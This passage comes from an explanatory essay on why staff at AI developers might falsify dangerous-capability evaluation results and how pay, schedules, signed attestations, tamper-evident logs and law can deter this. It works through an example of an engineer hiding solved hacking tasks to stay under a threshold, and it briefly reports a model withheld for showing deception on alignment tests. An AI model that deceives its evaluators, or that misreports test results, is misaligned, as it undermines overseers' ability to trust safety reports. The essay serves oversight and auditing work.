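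Sales staff have already promised customers the model by the launch date, so the delay looks like her fault when she sends the email. Shares give the people who read her report a reason to want the launch too. If a launch raises the company's value by 3%, someone with $1 million in shares gains $30,000. Her manager and the safety committee may well own more shares than she does, so the people who should question a 59 have a financial reason to welcome it.

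### How much people lie when nobody can catch them

Most people lie less than they would if they cared only about money. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid in proportion to it. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can compare a group's reports with what honest rolls would produce. On a scale where 0 is the average for an honest group and 1 is the average if everyone claims the maximum, the result was 0.23, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the maximum payment from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference.

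Many of those who did lie seem to have cared about how the lie looked. In almost every experiment with a six-sided die, participants reported the second-best number more often than chance would predict. In new experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues raised the chance of drawing the best outcome from 10% to 60%, and the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. They conclude that people want both to be honest and to appear honest, and a false claim to a common result attracts little suspicion. By the same reasoning, staff would find it easier to report a false pass at a company where every earlier model has passed.

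People also exaggerated less when the researchers could see the true draw, even though the procedure was designed to reassure them that lying would have no consequences. Test logs that others can read may therefore discourage some falsification even without a penalty. But $50 is much less than a $100,000 bonus, and nobody in these experiments had a deadline or a team to let down.

Setting a target can make people report their work less honestly. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven letters and one minute to make as many words as they could, in each of seven rounds. Some students were told only to do their best. Others had a difficult goal of nine words per round, and some of these also earned $2 each time they reached it. Afterwards the students marked their own work, with a dictionary and plenty of time, and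 ticked a box to say whether they had made nine valid words. They believed that nobody could match their answer sheets to their workbooks, but the researchers could, because each student had a unique set of letters in an extra final round.

| Instructions | Students | Overstated at least once | Overstated when one word short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
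| Goal of nine words | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

The goal alone roughly doubled the share of students who overstated their work. Money seemed to raise the share further, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with about 50 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Students with goals who sometimes lied averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted falling short. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the overstatements, because careless students should also have understated their successes, and students with goals did this much less often.

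Only one student in the paid group took money for a round they had admitted missing, and it was one dollar. Everyone else who took unearned money ticked the false box first. The false record seems to have helped them feel entitled to the money.

If this carries over to an AI developer, abolishing the launch bonus will not be enough if a dashboard still shows each team's pass rate, since a target can tempt staff to misreport even with no money attached. Abolishing all goals would hurt performance, since hundreds of studies, as Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge in *Goals Gone Wild*, have found that specific, challenging goals improve it. The company can keep goals for building and repairing models and set none for safety evaluation scores. Even a goal that looks harmless, such as finishing 12 planned tests by Friday, may tempt someone to log a test that nobody ran. Schweitzer and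 colleagues advise managers to be especially vigilant when employees are close to a goal or a deadline.

### When jobs depend on the score

Evidence from schools involves higher stakes. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standard test between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answers also showed suspicious patterns, such as many pupils giving the same answers to several questions in a row. Either sign can have an innocent cause, but the two rarely occur together unless someone has cheated.

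Jacob and Levitt found serious cheating in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms a year. To check their method, the school system retested some classes under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes and held up in the others. The true rate is probably higher, because the method missed many moderate cases when Jacob and Levitt altered answers themselves to test it.

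In 1996, according to The Chicago Reporter, the school board began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and warned that failure to improve could lead to dismissals. Low-scoring pupils also had to repeat a grade. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms, but not in average or high-achieving ones, where staff had little to fear. It was also less common in classes with more pupils whose scores did not count officially. This pattern fits a response to incentives much better than a few dishonest individuals, who would presumably work in good schools too.

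Teachers in New York altered exam scores with much less at stake for themselves. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied the state's high-school exit exams, which teachers marked at the pupils' own schools. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff. Neither performance pay nor the rules for judging schools explained the pattern. Dee and colleagues conclude that an important motive was to help pupils avoid the consequences of failing. An engineer might likewise make a result look better than it was to spare her team another month of weekend work, and changing her bonus would do little to prevent that.

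New York's procedures made it easier for schools to raise pupils' scores out of kindness. Mathematics and science papers that scored from 60 to 64, just below the 65 that most pupils needed, had to be marked again. This was meant to catch errors, but it gave schools another chance to add points to papers that had just failed, without a similar check on papers that had just passed. In 2011 the state stopped schools from re-scoring papers just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. A developer that repeats only tests with unwelcome results would introduce the same bias, so its rule for repeating tests should not depend on the result.

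### Daihatsu's fixed launch dates

The clearest industrial case is Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars that Toyota owns. In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, Daihatsu admitted that staff had altered the door linings of cars for side-collision tests, so the cars they tested differed from the ones on sale. The admission covered about 88,000 vehicles. In December, an independent committee reported 174 further irregularities in 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models and three engines. The oldest dated from 1989, and the irregularities had become more frequent since 2014. Daihatsu suspended shipments of every model it was making.

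In some crash tests, staff set off the airbag with a timer, although the cars on sale relied on a control unit with sensors to do it. In a headrest test, they recorded the driver's seat result as the passenger's seat result. An AI developer's staff would do much the same if they recorded an old model's score as the final version's.

The committee first pointed to the schedule. In 2011 Daihatsu had launched the Mira e:S after an unusually short development period, and its success encouraged the company to develop later cars just as quickly. Planners treated the launch date as fixed, and the certification tests came near the end, so delays at any earlier stage left less time for them. Staff felt they had to pass a crash test at the first attempt, since a failure could mean another prototype and a late launch.

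The committee found no evidence that department heads or more senior managers had ordered the falsification or knowingly tolerated it. It still said the executives deserved the blame before the test staff, whom it described as ordinary employees under extreme pressure. Managers had little involvement in the tests, so an employee with a failing car had nobody at hand who could move the date. Few people outside the test group understood its work well enough to notice a false entry. Daihatsu later said it would make its standard development schedule about 1.4 times as long.

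People who have falsified a test have an incentive to blame the schedule, and the committee relied partly on what employees told it. But the falsification went on for three decades, which supports their account, because it is hard to believe that Daihatsu kept hiring dishonest testers for that long. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a crash test destroys a car, whereas an engineer can repeat a software test for the price of the computing. In both industries, though, most of the time goes into fixing the product after it fails, and a fixed launch date leaves no time for that.

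### Launch pressure at OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI shortly before publishing an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks necessary. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges whether a model is too risky to release, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches.

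In the passages that newspapers quoted, Robinson describes a shortage of time and does not accuse anyone of falsifying a report. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that he considered staying to fight for change, but thought this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. People with no time to argue over a doubtful number in an internal report tend to let it pass. Back-to-back launches may make this worse. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes research that links consecutive high goals to mental depletion and unethical behaviour.

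Similar complaints go back at least to May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his criticism of the company's priorities. Both men spoke after leaving, and neither account measures how often pressure changed a result.

OpenAI disputes this picture, telling reporters that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. For example, it called off the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after internal tests, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception.

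That decision is evidence in the company's favour, because somebody reported bad results about an important product and the company acted on them. An engineer deciding whether to report bad results would also want to know what happened to the people who ran the tests, including whether their bonuses suffered. Robinson believes that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies. His view deserves weight because the executives who would redesign the pay have their own reasons to want launches, but a willing board can still change a good deal.

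### Separating evaluators from the launch team

The most direct change is to ensure that nobody who runs or scores a safety evaluation gains when the model passes. Evaluators would report to someone who is not responsible for the launch and who sets their bonuses by the quality of their work, such as whether another team could reproduce their results from their logs. Promotions matter as much as bonuses. An evaluator who hopes to join the launch team next year still has a reason to please its leader, so the people who decide on her transfer should not be able to hold an unwelcome result against her.

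Shares are harder to separate from launches, because an evaluator who owns part of the company gains from a launch whoever her manager is. The company could pay evaluators in cash instead, but some would want extra money for giving up the chance of a large gain, and others would take a job in model training. If 20 evaluators each need another $50,000 a year, the change costs $1 million a year, as much as one missed falsehood cost the company in the earlier example. A cheaper but weaker option is to let evaluators keep their shares but bar them from selling any for a year after the launch of a model they tested. By then, outsiders may have found what the tests missed.

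New York's exams provide the best evidence for separation. In 2012 the state had teachers from other schools mark the papers, and the remaining manipulation disappeared. Those teachers had no ties to the pupils, and anyone who knew the subject could do the marking.

Separation faces a serious objection when the work is testing an AI model, because the people who trained the model know which prompts confuse it, which tools it handles well and how long to let it work. Evaluators without that knowledge may draw out less of its ability and honestly report that it solved 48 tasks when it could have solved 62. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this mistake has the same effect as the falsification that separation was supposed to prevent. Even METR needed information from OpenAI to reach a view of GPT-5.6 Sol.

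The objection applies much more to separate access than to separate pay. Evaluators can sit beside the training team, read its notes and use its best tools while someone else decides their bonuses. Engineers who know the model can also help elicit its best performance, while evaluators with no stake in the launch choose the scoring rule, mark the attempts and write the report. Because the engineers might hold back their best prompts, the company can have both groups test the model independently and use the higher score, so that a weak effort by one group cannot pull the result below the other's score.

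This rule doubles the cost of testing and causes more false alarms. With a standard deviation of five tasks, the higher of two scores is on average almost three tasks above the model's true average. A model whose true average is 58 would typically score about 61 and trigger safeguards it did not need. The company can accept this as a safety margin or raise the threshold slightly, provided it does so before anyone sees the scores.

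### Paying for problems that staff find

A company can also pay staff for finding a dangerous capability or a fault in a test, but this has a limited effect while launch bonuses remain. For the engineer with $100,000 to gain and $600,000 to lose, a $20,000 reward for reporting the problem honestly lowers the break-even chance of detection from 14% to about 11%. If $70,000 of her gain is a launch bonus and the company abolishes it instead, the break-even chance falls to about 5%.

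Rewards for reporting problems can also lead staff to falsify reports. They may exaggerate a minor flaw, split one finding into three, or hold back a discovery until the reward is larger. Someone outside the team should therefore confirm each finding before the company pays. It is safer still to reward the search itself, so that an evaluator who documents a thorough test and finds nothing earns as much as a colleague who finds something alarming, and neither has a financial reason to inflate the result.

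### A date and a threshold with some give

Launch planners can leave room for bad news by setting the date only after the safety evaluations finish, or by announcing a range of dates and keeping several weeks in reserve. Someone outside the launch team should be able to use the reserve without the product manager's permission. The company should leave the delay out of everybody's performance review, including the product manager's, because a manager who loses money over a late launch will pass the pressure on to others.

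Delay is expensive, and teams tend to use up any known reserve time in a launch schedule through ordinary lateness. A company can guard against this by releasing the reserve only when a recorded test result calls for it, and by launching early if nobody needs it. The company will sometimes lose customers to a faster rival. A board that finds this unacceptable should recognise that it is asking evaluators to deliver good news by a certain date.

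The company can also split the threshold into smaller steps. Suppose it replaces the single six-week delay at 60 tasks with two weeks' worth of safeguards at 50, another two at 60 and another two at 70. Hiding three tasks then saves the engineer two weeks instead of six. More scores will fall near a threshold, so more people may be slightly tempted to hide results, but fewer will be strongly tempted. Some dangers don't come in degrees, and for those a company may have to keep a single threshold and monitor it closely.

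### Deferring pay and taking it back

A company pays a deferred bonus later, on condition that the report behind it holds up. Clawback lets the company recover money it has already paid. Both help because false reports often come to light slowly. Suppose a falsified evaluation has a 10% chance of discovery in each year after the launch. The chance of discovery rises to 19% within two years and 34% within four. If the company can reach both the bonus and the $600,000 for two years, the engineer who stood to gain $100,000 no longer profits from falsifying. For the research lead with $2 million at stake, that period would have to be 14 years, so deferral can't replace reducing his stake.

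Withholding money is much easier than recovering it. An employee may have spent a bonus or paid tax on it, and California's labour code generally forbids employers to take back wages they have paid. When a listed company in the United States makes certain corrections to its accounts, it must recover excess incentive pay from its executives, whether or not anyone was at fault. That duty depends on financial results and covers only executives, so a false safety evaluation by an engineer would not normally trigger it. A developer would have to write its own terms into share grants and bonus agreements before the work starts.

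Those terms should require a finding of falsification, not merely a wrong number. Clawback without fault may suit a chief executive whose bonus depended on figures that turned out to be false, but an engineer who could lose four years' pay over an honest mistake will look for a job that involves no testing. Deferring pay also affects staff who never do anything wrong. Money that arrives in four years is worth less to them than money now, so the company will probably have to offer more of it.

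Clawback can discourage corrections. Suppose the engineer discovers in March that her January score was wrong. If correcting it puts her bonus at risk, she has a reason to keep quiet, and if she does, her honest error becomes knowing falsification. The agreement should let anyone who promptly corrects her own honest mistake keep her pay. Someone who confesses to a deliberate falsehood before anyone else finds it might lose the bonus but keep her older shares, so that she still has a reason to confess.

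The company also has reasons not to take back a bonus. If it does so over a false safety report, it must admit that the report was false, perhaps after customers and regulators have relied on it. Managers who approved the report will be tempted to call the false statements a misunderstanding. Directors who had no part in the launch, and whose pay did not depend on it, should therefore decide whether to take back the bonus.

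## Making a named person answerable for each report

A board that wants to take back a bonus over a false report has to show who made the false statement and what that person knew. If the report is a slide that five people edited, each can blame another. An attestation, a signed statement by a named person that a report is true and complete, makes it harder to shift blame because it records in advance what each person claimed to know.

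### What the signer states

The engineer who ran an evaluation, rather than her director, should sign the report, because the director has seen only the result. The statement she signs also has to be specific. An engineer who deleted eight successful attempts from the log and reported 54 successes in 92 attempts could defend a signed statement that her report was "accurate", since her arithmetic was correct, but not one that the log contained every attempt.

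A useful attestation therefore covers the data, the method, the omissions and the elicitation separately. If she had reported all 62 successes, hers might read as follows.

> *Evaluation:* 100 hacking tasks, protocol version 3. *Model:* build 418, the version we propose to launch. *Result:* 62 tasks solved. The threshold is 60.
>
> *Data.* I ran this evaluation from 9 to 11 March. Log 207 contains every attempt, including those that crashed.
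>
> *Method.* I scored the attempts by the rules in the protocol and made no exceptions.
>
> *Omissions.* An earlier run stopped after 31 tasks when a server failed. The model had solved 20 of them. I know of no other result that would change a reader's conclusion.
>
> *Elicitation.* The model had a code editor and ten attempts at each task. I chose no setting in order to raise or lower the score. A larger computing budget might have produced a higher one.
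>
> *Doubts.* I read the transcripts of all the successes but few of the failures. A colleague would count task 71 as a failure.
>
> *Name, signature, date and time.*

The sentence about settings covers whether she weakened the test on purpose, which the log cannot show. Her signature doesn't prove that she didn't, but if she did, she has told a specific lie that a message to a friend could later expose. The words "I know of" protect her if she makes an honest mistake, because her statement is still true even when a fault that nobody noticed hid another result.

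### Following a result from signature to signature

The team lead signs a shorter statement. He names the attestation he relied on, lists what he checked himself (ten of the transcripts, for example), and records any figure or caveat he changed. He also states whether anyone has warned him of a problem with the test, so that he cannot later claim he had no reason to investigate. Whoever drafts the committee's paper, the system card or a filing to a regulator signs the same kind of statement.

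Suppose the board hears that the model "came in just under the threshold". An investigator can trace that claim back to where the figure changed. The engineer and the team lead both signed for 62 tasks, but the committee's paper gives 58, so the figure changed when a product manager drafted the paper. If he recorded that he had rescored four attempts and explained why, he disagreed openly and the committee could judge his reasons. If he signed a statement that he had changed nothing, that statement was false, and the investigator still has to find out whether he knew it.

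Too many signatures can weaken accountability. If 40 people sign off on a launch, each may assume somebody else checked. It helps to ask every signer to name at least one thing they personally verified, and to drop those who can't.

People with power over the schedule also have to sign. At Daihatsu, if only the testers had signed, the blame would have fallen on the people with the least say over the launch date. The head of a launch can sign a statement that they asked nobody for a particular result and that the schedule left time for every planned test, except any listed as cut.

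### Records that show later changes

A signature on a log proves little if someone can edit the log afterwards. Drug manufacturers face the same problem, because a failed laboratory test can mean losing a whole batch and an inspector may not arrive for months. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on record-keeping under good manufacturing practice, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), calls for data that are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Three of these principles need some adapting for AI.

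| Principle | In a drug laboratory | In an evaluation log |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Analysts use their own logins and never share one | Every run, edit and exclusion carries one person's name |
| Contemporaneous | Analysts record a result when they get it, and do not copy it later from scrap paper | Software writes each attempt to the log as it ends |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the instrument's own electronic data as well as the printed chart | The company keeps the full transcripts and the scoring script as well as the spreadsheet |

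The guidance also describes an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped record that lets a reviewer reconstruct who created, changed or deleted an entry. Federal rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) add that changes must not obscure earlier entries. Under such rules, an engineer could still correct a wrong score, but the old score would remain visible beside the new one. She could also still exclude eight attempts as crashes, but the FDA expects laboratories to keep rejected results and document a scientific reason for rejecting them. If she had to do the same, a reviewer could easily find any reasons that the transcripts contradicted.

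Software can make secret edits harder still. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, altering the entry for attempt 30 means its hash no longer matches the one recorded with attempt 31. An engineer who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the system should send the latest one each night to somebody outside her team, such as the board's auditor. If she then rewrites Monday's results on Thursday, her new hashes won't match the ones already sent. The attestation should quote the final hash, which ties her signature to one version of the log.

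None of this shows that an entry was true when someone made it. An engineer could try several weak set-ups on another machine and log only the one she liked, and every hash would match. The company can catch some unlogged runs by comparing the evaluation log with the computing cluster's list of jobs, which another team keeps. If the cluster ran five evaluation jobs and the log contains one, someone has to explain the other four.

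The drug industry's experience also suggests keeping expectations modest. The FDA wrote its guidance because its inspectors were finding a growing number of data-integrity violations, even though the industry had worked under detailed record rules for decades. Those rules made violations easier to find but did not stop them.

### Whether signing makes people honest

For several years, psychologists and governments believed that a signature could make people more honest as well as preserve evidence. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) claimed that people lie less if they sign a form before filling it in, in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end*. In one laboratory experiment, participants earned money for each number puzzle they said they had solved. Of those who signed at the top of the claim form, 37% overstated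 their results, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment with about 13,000 customers of a car insurer, people who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

The same five researchers and two others then tested the effect again in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They ran five related experiments with 4,559 participants and a direct repeat of the laboratory experiment with 1,235, and found that the position of the signature made no difference. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileages before anyone signed, which random assignment should have prevented.

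In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The mileages customers had supposedly driven were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, with almost none above that, whereas real mileages cluster around an average. The later odometer readings also lacked the round numbers people tend to give when reporting their own mileage. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. Dan Ariely, the co-author who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them.

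Two years later, Data Colada alleged that someone had also tampered with the laboratory data. Part of its evidence was a hidden file in the spreadsheet that served as a crude, accidental audit trail. The file preserved an earlier order of the rows, which suggested that somebody had moved participants between groups. Harvard found that Francesca Gino, who was responsible for the laboratory experiment, had committed research misconduct, which she denies.

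These experiments compared two places to sign, so they don't show whether a promise of honesty works better than no promise. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played an online tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. But Kettle and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, showed honesty messages, including a declaration to confirm, to some of 627,242 taxpayers in Guatemala just before they filed, and found no effect on what they declared. An engineer who signs dozens of attestations a year is probably more like those taxpayers than like someone who takes one oath in an online game.

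A signature might still work by making people expect to answer for their work. The closest test comes from auditing. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied a British rule that made the partner in charge of an audit sign it in his or her own name. Afterwards, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, and auditors issued more qualified opinions but also charged more. The rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found no clear improvement in audits after the United States began disclosing partners' names in 2017. A developer should therefore require signed attestations mainly for the evidence they create, since they may not make staff more honest.

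### Who pays for a false statement about AI risk

Several laws now penalise false statements about AI risk, but they mostly penalise companies. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to a "frontier developer", which it defines as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, has extra duties, including publishing a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk.

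Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they follow their own frameworks. Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An invented result about a chatbot's political bias would normally fall outside this definition.

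The ban covers every frontier developer, but only large ones face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). Only California's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, which also lists the good-faith exception among the later amendments.

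That exception covers a statement made in good faith that was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the engineer hides three solved tasks and the company, believing her, publishes a score of 59. The company would claim good faith, although a court might treat her knowledge as the company's. Whether its belief was reasonable would probably depend on what it had done to check. A company with specific attestations, protected logs and random audits would have a much better defence than one that copied the number from a slide.

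The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as rewritten, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same ban and exception, with penalties on large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original version prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in required documents, according to the National Law Review. Under the new wording, the state does not have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or misleading. The rewrite also weakened the law's connection to particular people. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original required companies to designate senior compliance personnel in their safety protocols, whereas the new version asks for a description of "internal governance practices".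 Companies must still name three contacts, but the contacts' job is to receive the state's inquiries.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its penalties mirror New York's. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. In the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the lead auditor must sign a certification of the results, but no engineer or executive at the developer has to certify anything. The audit must also assess how the company designates and empowers the senior people responsible for compliance. The penalty clause in that version does not list misleading the auditor as a violation.

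The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Negligence is enough, so a company could be fined for a careless mistake that would not count as falsification. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, so it does not cover the provider's employees.

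The Act has a separate fine for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, the fine is up to €7.5 million or, "if the offender is an undertaking", up to a percentage of turnover. This wording suggests that an offender need not be a business, so an individual might conceivably be fined. But the fine applies to answers to official requests, which few engineers send in their own name.

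These fines deter an engineer only if they change what her employer does. In the inspection game, staff falsified 2% of reports when a missed falsehood cost the company $1 million. Adding a 5% chance that the state would discover the falsehood and fine the company $1 million would raise the expected loss by only $50,000 and lower the share of false reports to 1.9%. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the largest EU fine would be $600 million. A 5% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $30 million, which would justify many audits.

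### When the falsehood stays inside the company

If the engineer's false score reaches only the safety committee, it may not break the state laws' ban on false statements by a developer, since it would be hard to argue that an engineer's memo to her manager is a statement by the company. The company might still be liable, however. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, points out that the commitments in a company's framework are legally binding in California. If the framework promises a test of the final version and an employee only pretends to run it, the company has violated its framework even if it never publishes the result. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so a false internal report can lead to a false filing within months.

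Compute reports fit these laws less well because a false compute total is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. If it hides that a model has passed 10²⁶ operations, the company may never publish the documents it owes. The state can penalise a large developer for not publishing them, but only if the state finds out.

An engineer who falsifies a report can face federal criminal charges. Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, with up to five years in prison in most cases. It does not normally cover a memo that stays in the company or a filing that goes only to a state, but it can apply even when someone else sends the document to the federal government. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), a defence contractor's employee had lied on a security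 questionnaire, which his employer forwarded to the Defense Department. He said he had not known it would go there, but the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew a federal agency was involved. Prosecutors could make a similar argument against an engineer whose false log ends up with federal evaluators.

Section 1519 of the same title covers purely internal records, but only if someone falsifies them intending to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal matter. It would not cover changing a log just to please a product manager.

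### Two laws that name individuals

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's approach to federal securities law, because the state requires disclosure and does not decide which models are acceptable. Securities law goes further in holding individuals responsible. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement, that they are responsible for the company's controls, and that they have told the auditors about any fraud by employees with a significant role in financial controls. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly signs a false certification can face ten years in prison, or 20 if the act is wilful.

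These certifications stop executives from claiming that the accounts were somebody else's job, but executives can still say that their subordinates deceived them. In 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, although several of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Many companies therefore ask managers lower down to sign too, which produces a chain like the one for the 62 tasks, though Congress did not require this. Separately, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 13b2-1 prohibits anyone from falsifying a listed company's accounting records, even records that stay inside the company. The rule would not normally cover a log of hacking tasks, because such a log is not usually an accounting record.

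US nuclear regulation comes closest to what an AI regulator would need. Section 50.5 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to companies that hold or seek a reactor licence, to their contractors, and to the employees of both. None of them may deliberately give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the licensed company information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the Commission. A technician who records a valve inspection that never happened breaks the rule when she hands the form to her supervisor. The rule also covers deliberate misconduct that would have put the company in violation if nobody had caught it. The Commission can issue an order barring the person from licensed nuclear work, which can end a career.

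A similar rule for AI would apply to the engineer as soon as she sent 54 of 92 to her team lead, whether or not the company published it. It would cover only deliberate acts, so a team lead who recklessly ignored a warning would not break it. It would also need a regulator that had decided which results matter, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to obtain a licence.

| Law | Who can face the penalty | Does a false report that stays inside the company break it? |
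|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Only indirectly, for example if the company thereby breaks its own framework |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Model providers | Only if it leads the company to break another duty under the Act |
| Title 18, section 1001 | Any person | Normally no |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Chief executive and chief financial officer | No |
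| SEC rule 13b2-1 | Any person | Yes, if it is an accounting record of a listed company |
| Title 10, section 50.5 | Licensees, applicants, contractors and their employees | Yes, if it is deliberate and matters to the regulator |

Legislators who want to fine individuals can set a lower maximum for them, as California does for accountants. For certain violations, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 5116.2* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first offence, but only $50,000 if the licence holder is a natural person. A fine of that size would do little to deter the engineer who already risks $600,000, because it would lower her break-even chance of detection only from about 14% to 13%. She would lose far more from a ban on testing frontier models or a public finding that she had lied.

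### Staff who write less down

An engineer who may have to answer for a sentence has a reason not to write it. She can raise her doubts only by phone, leave a side experiment out of the log, or let a lawyer change "I think the model was holding back" to "performance was consistent with expectations". Managers then know less than they did before anyone had to sign, and investigators lose the informal notes that would have shown what people thought. Companies may also withhold information. One reader argues in a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* that the ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk.

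Automatic logging addresses part of this objection, because the engineer cannot leave out an attempt that the software has already recorded. The company can also refuse to count a test whose record is incomplete, so that leaving things out delays the launch and protects nobody. SB 53 places a similar condition on large developers, which must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results before releasing a new model.

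The rules can also make candour the safest choice for the person who signs. A report is falsified only if it misleads, so an engineer who suspects that a score is too low can protect herself by saying so in the report. This works only if the company never uses a recorded doubt as evidence of poor work. Rough notes need no signature, as long as the company keeps them.

The objection still partly holds. Automatic logs do not capture what an engineer thinks of a strange transcript, and no rule can make her write it down. Some good engineers will also avoid testing jobs that come with personal liability, especially if colleagues who train models carry none. A company can at least check whether staff have become less candid by counting the doubts, exclusions and disagreements they record before and after it introduces attestation. If a team that used to record a dozen a month now records one,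 the most likely explanation is that people have become afraid to write them down, and the company should narrow what they have to sign for.

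## Checking safety and testing reports

An attestation records what each person claimed, but somebody still has to check whether the claims are true. Software can recompute the result from the raw log for almost nothing per report. A colleague can review the test's settings and exclusions in a day or so. Repeating the test with a second team might cost $20,000, the price of an audit in the earlier examples. An outside organisation checking the report may need weeks of access to staff and systems. A company needs several of these checks because the expensive ones miss some lies that the cheaper ones catch.

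### Comparing the report with the raw log

The engineer who recorded eight solved tasks as crashes reported a score of 54 out of 92. Before her report reaches the safety committee, a program recalculates the score from the log, using the scoring rules in the protocol. It also checks that the number of tasks matches the protocol and that the model version is the one the company plans to launch. The protocol lists 100 tasks, so the program flags the missing eight. If it also searches for "crashes" whose transcripts contain a correct answer, it exposes her lie within a few minutes.

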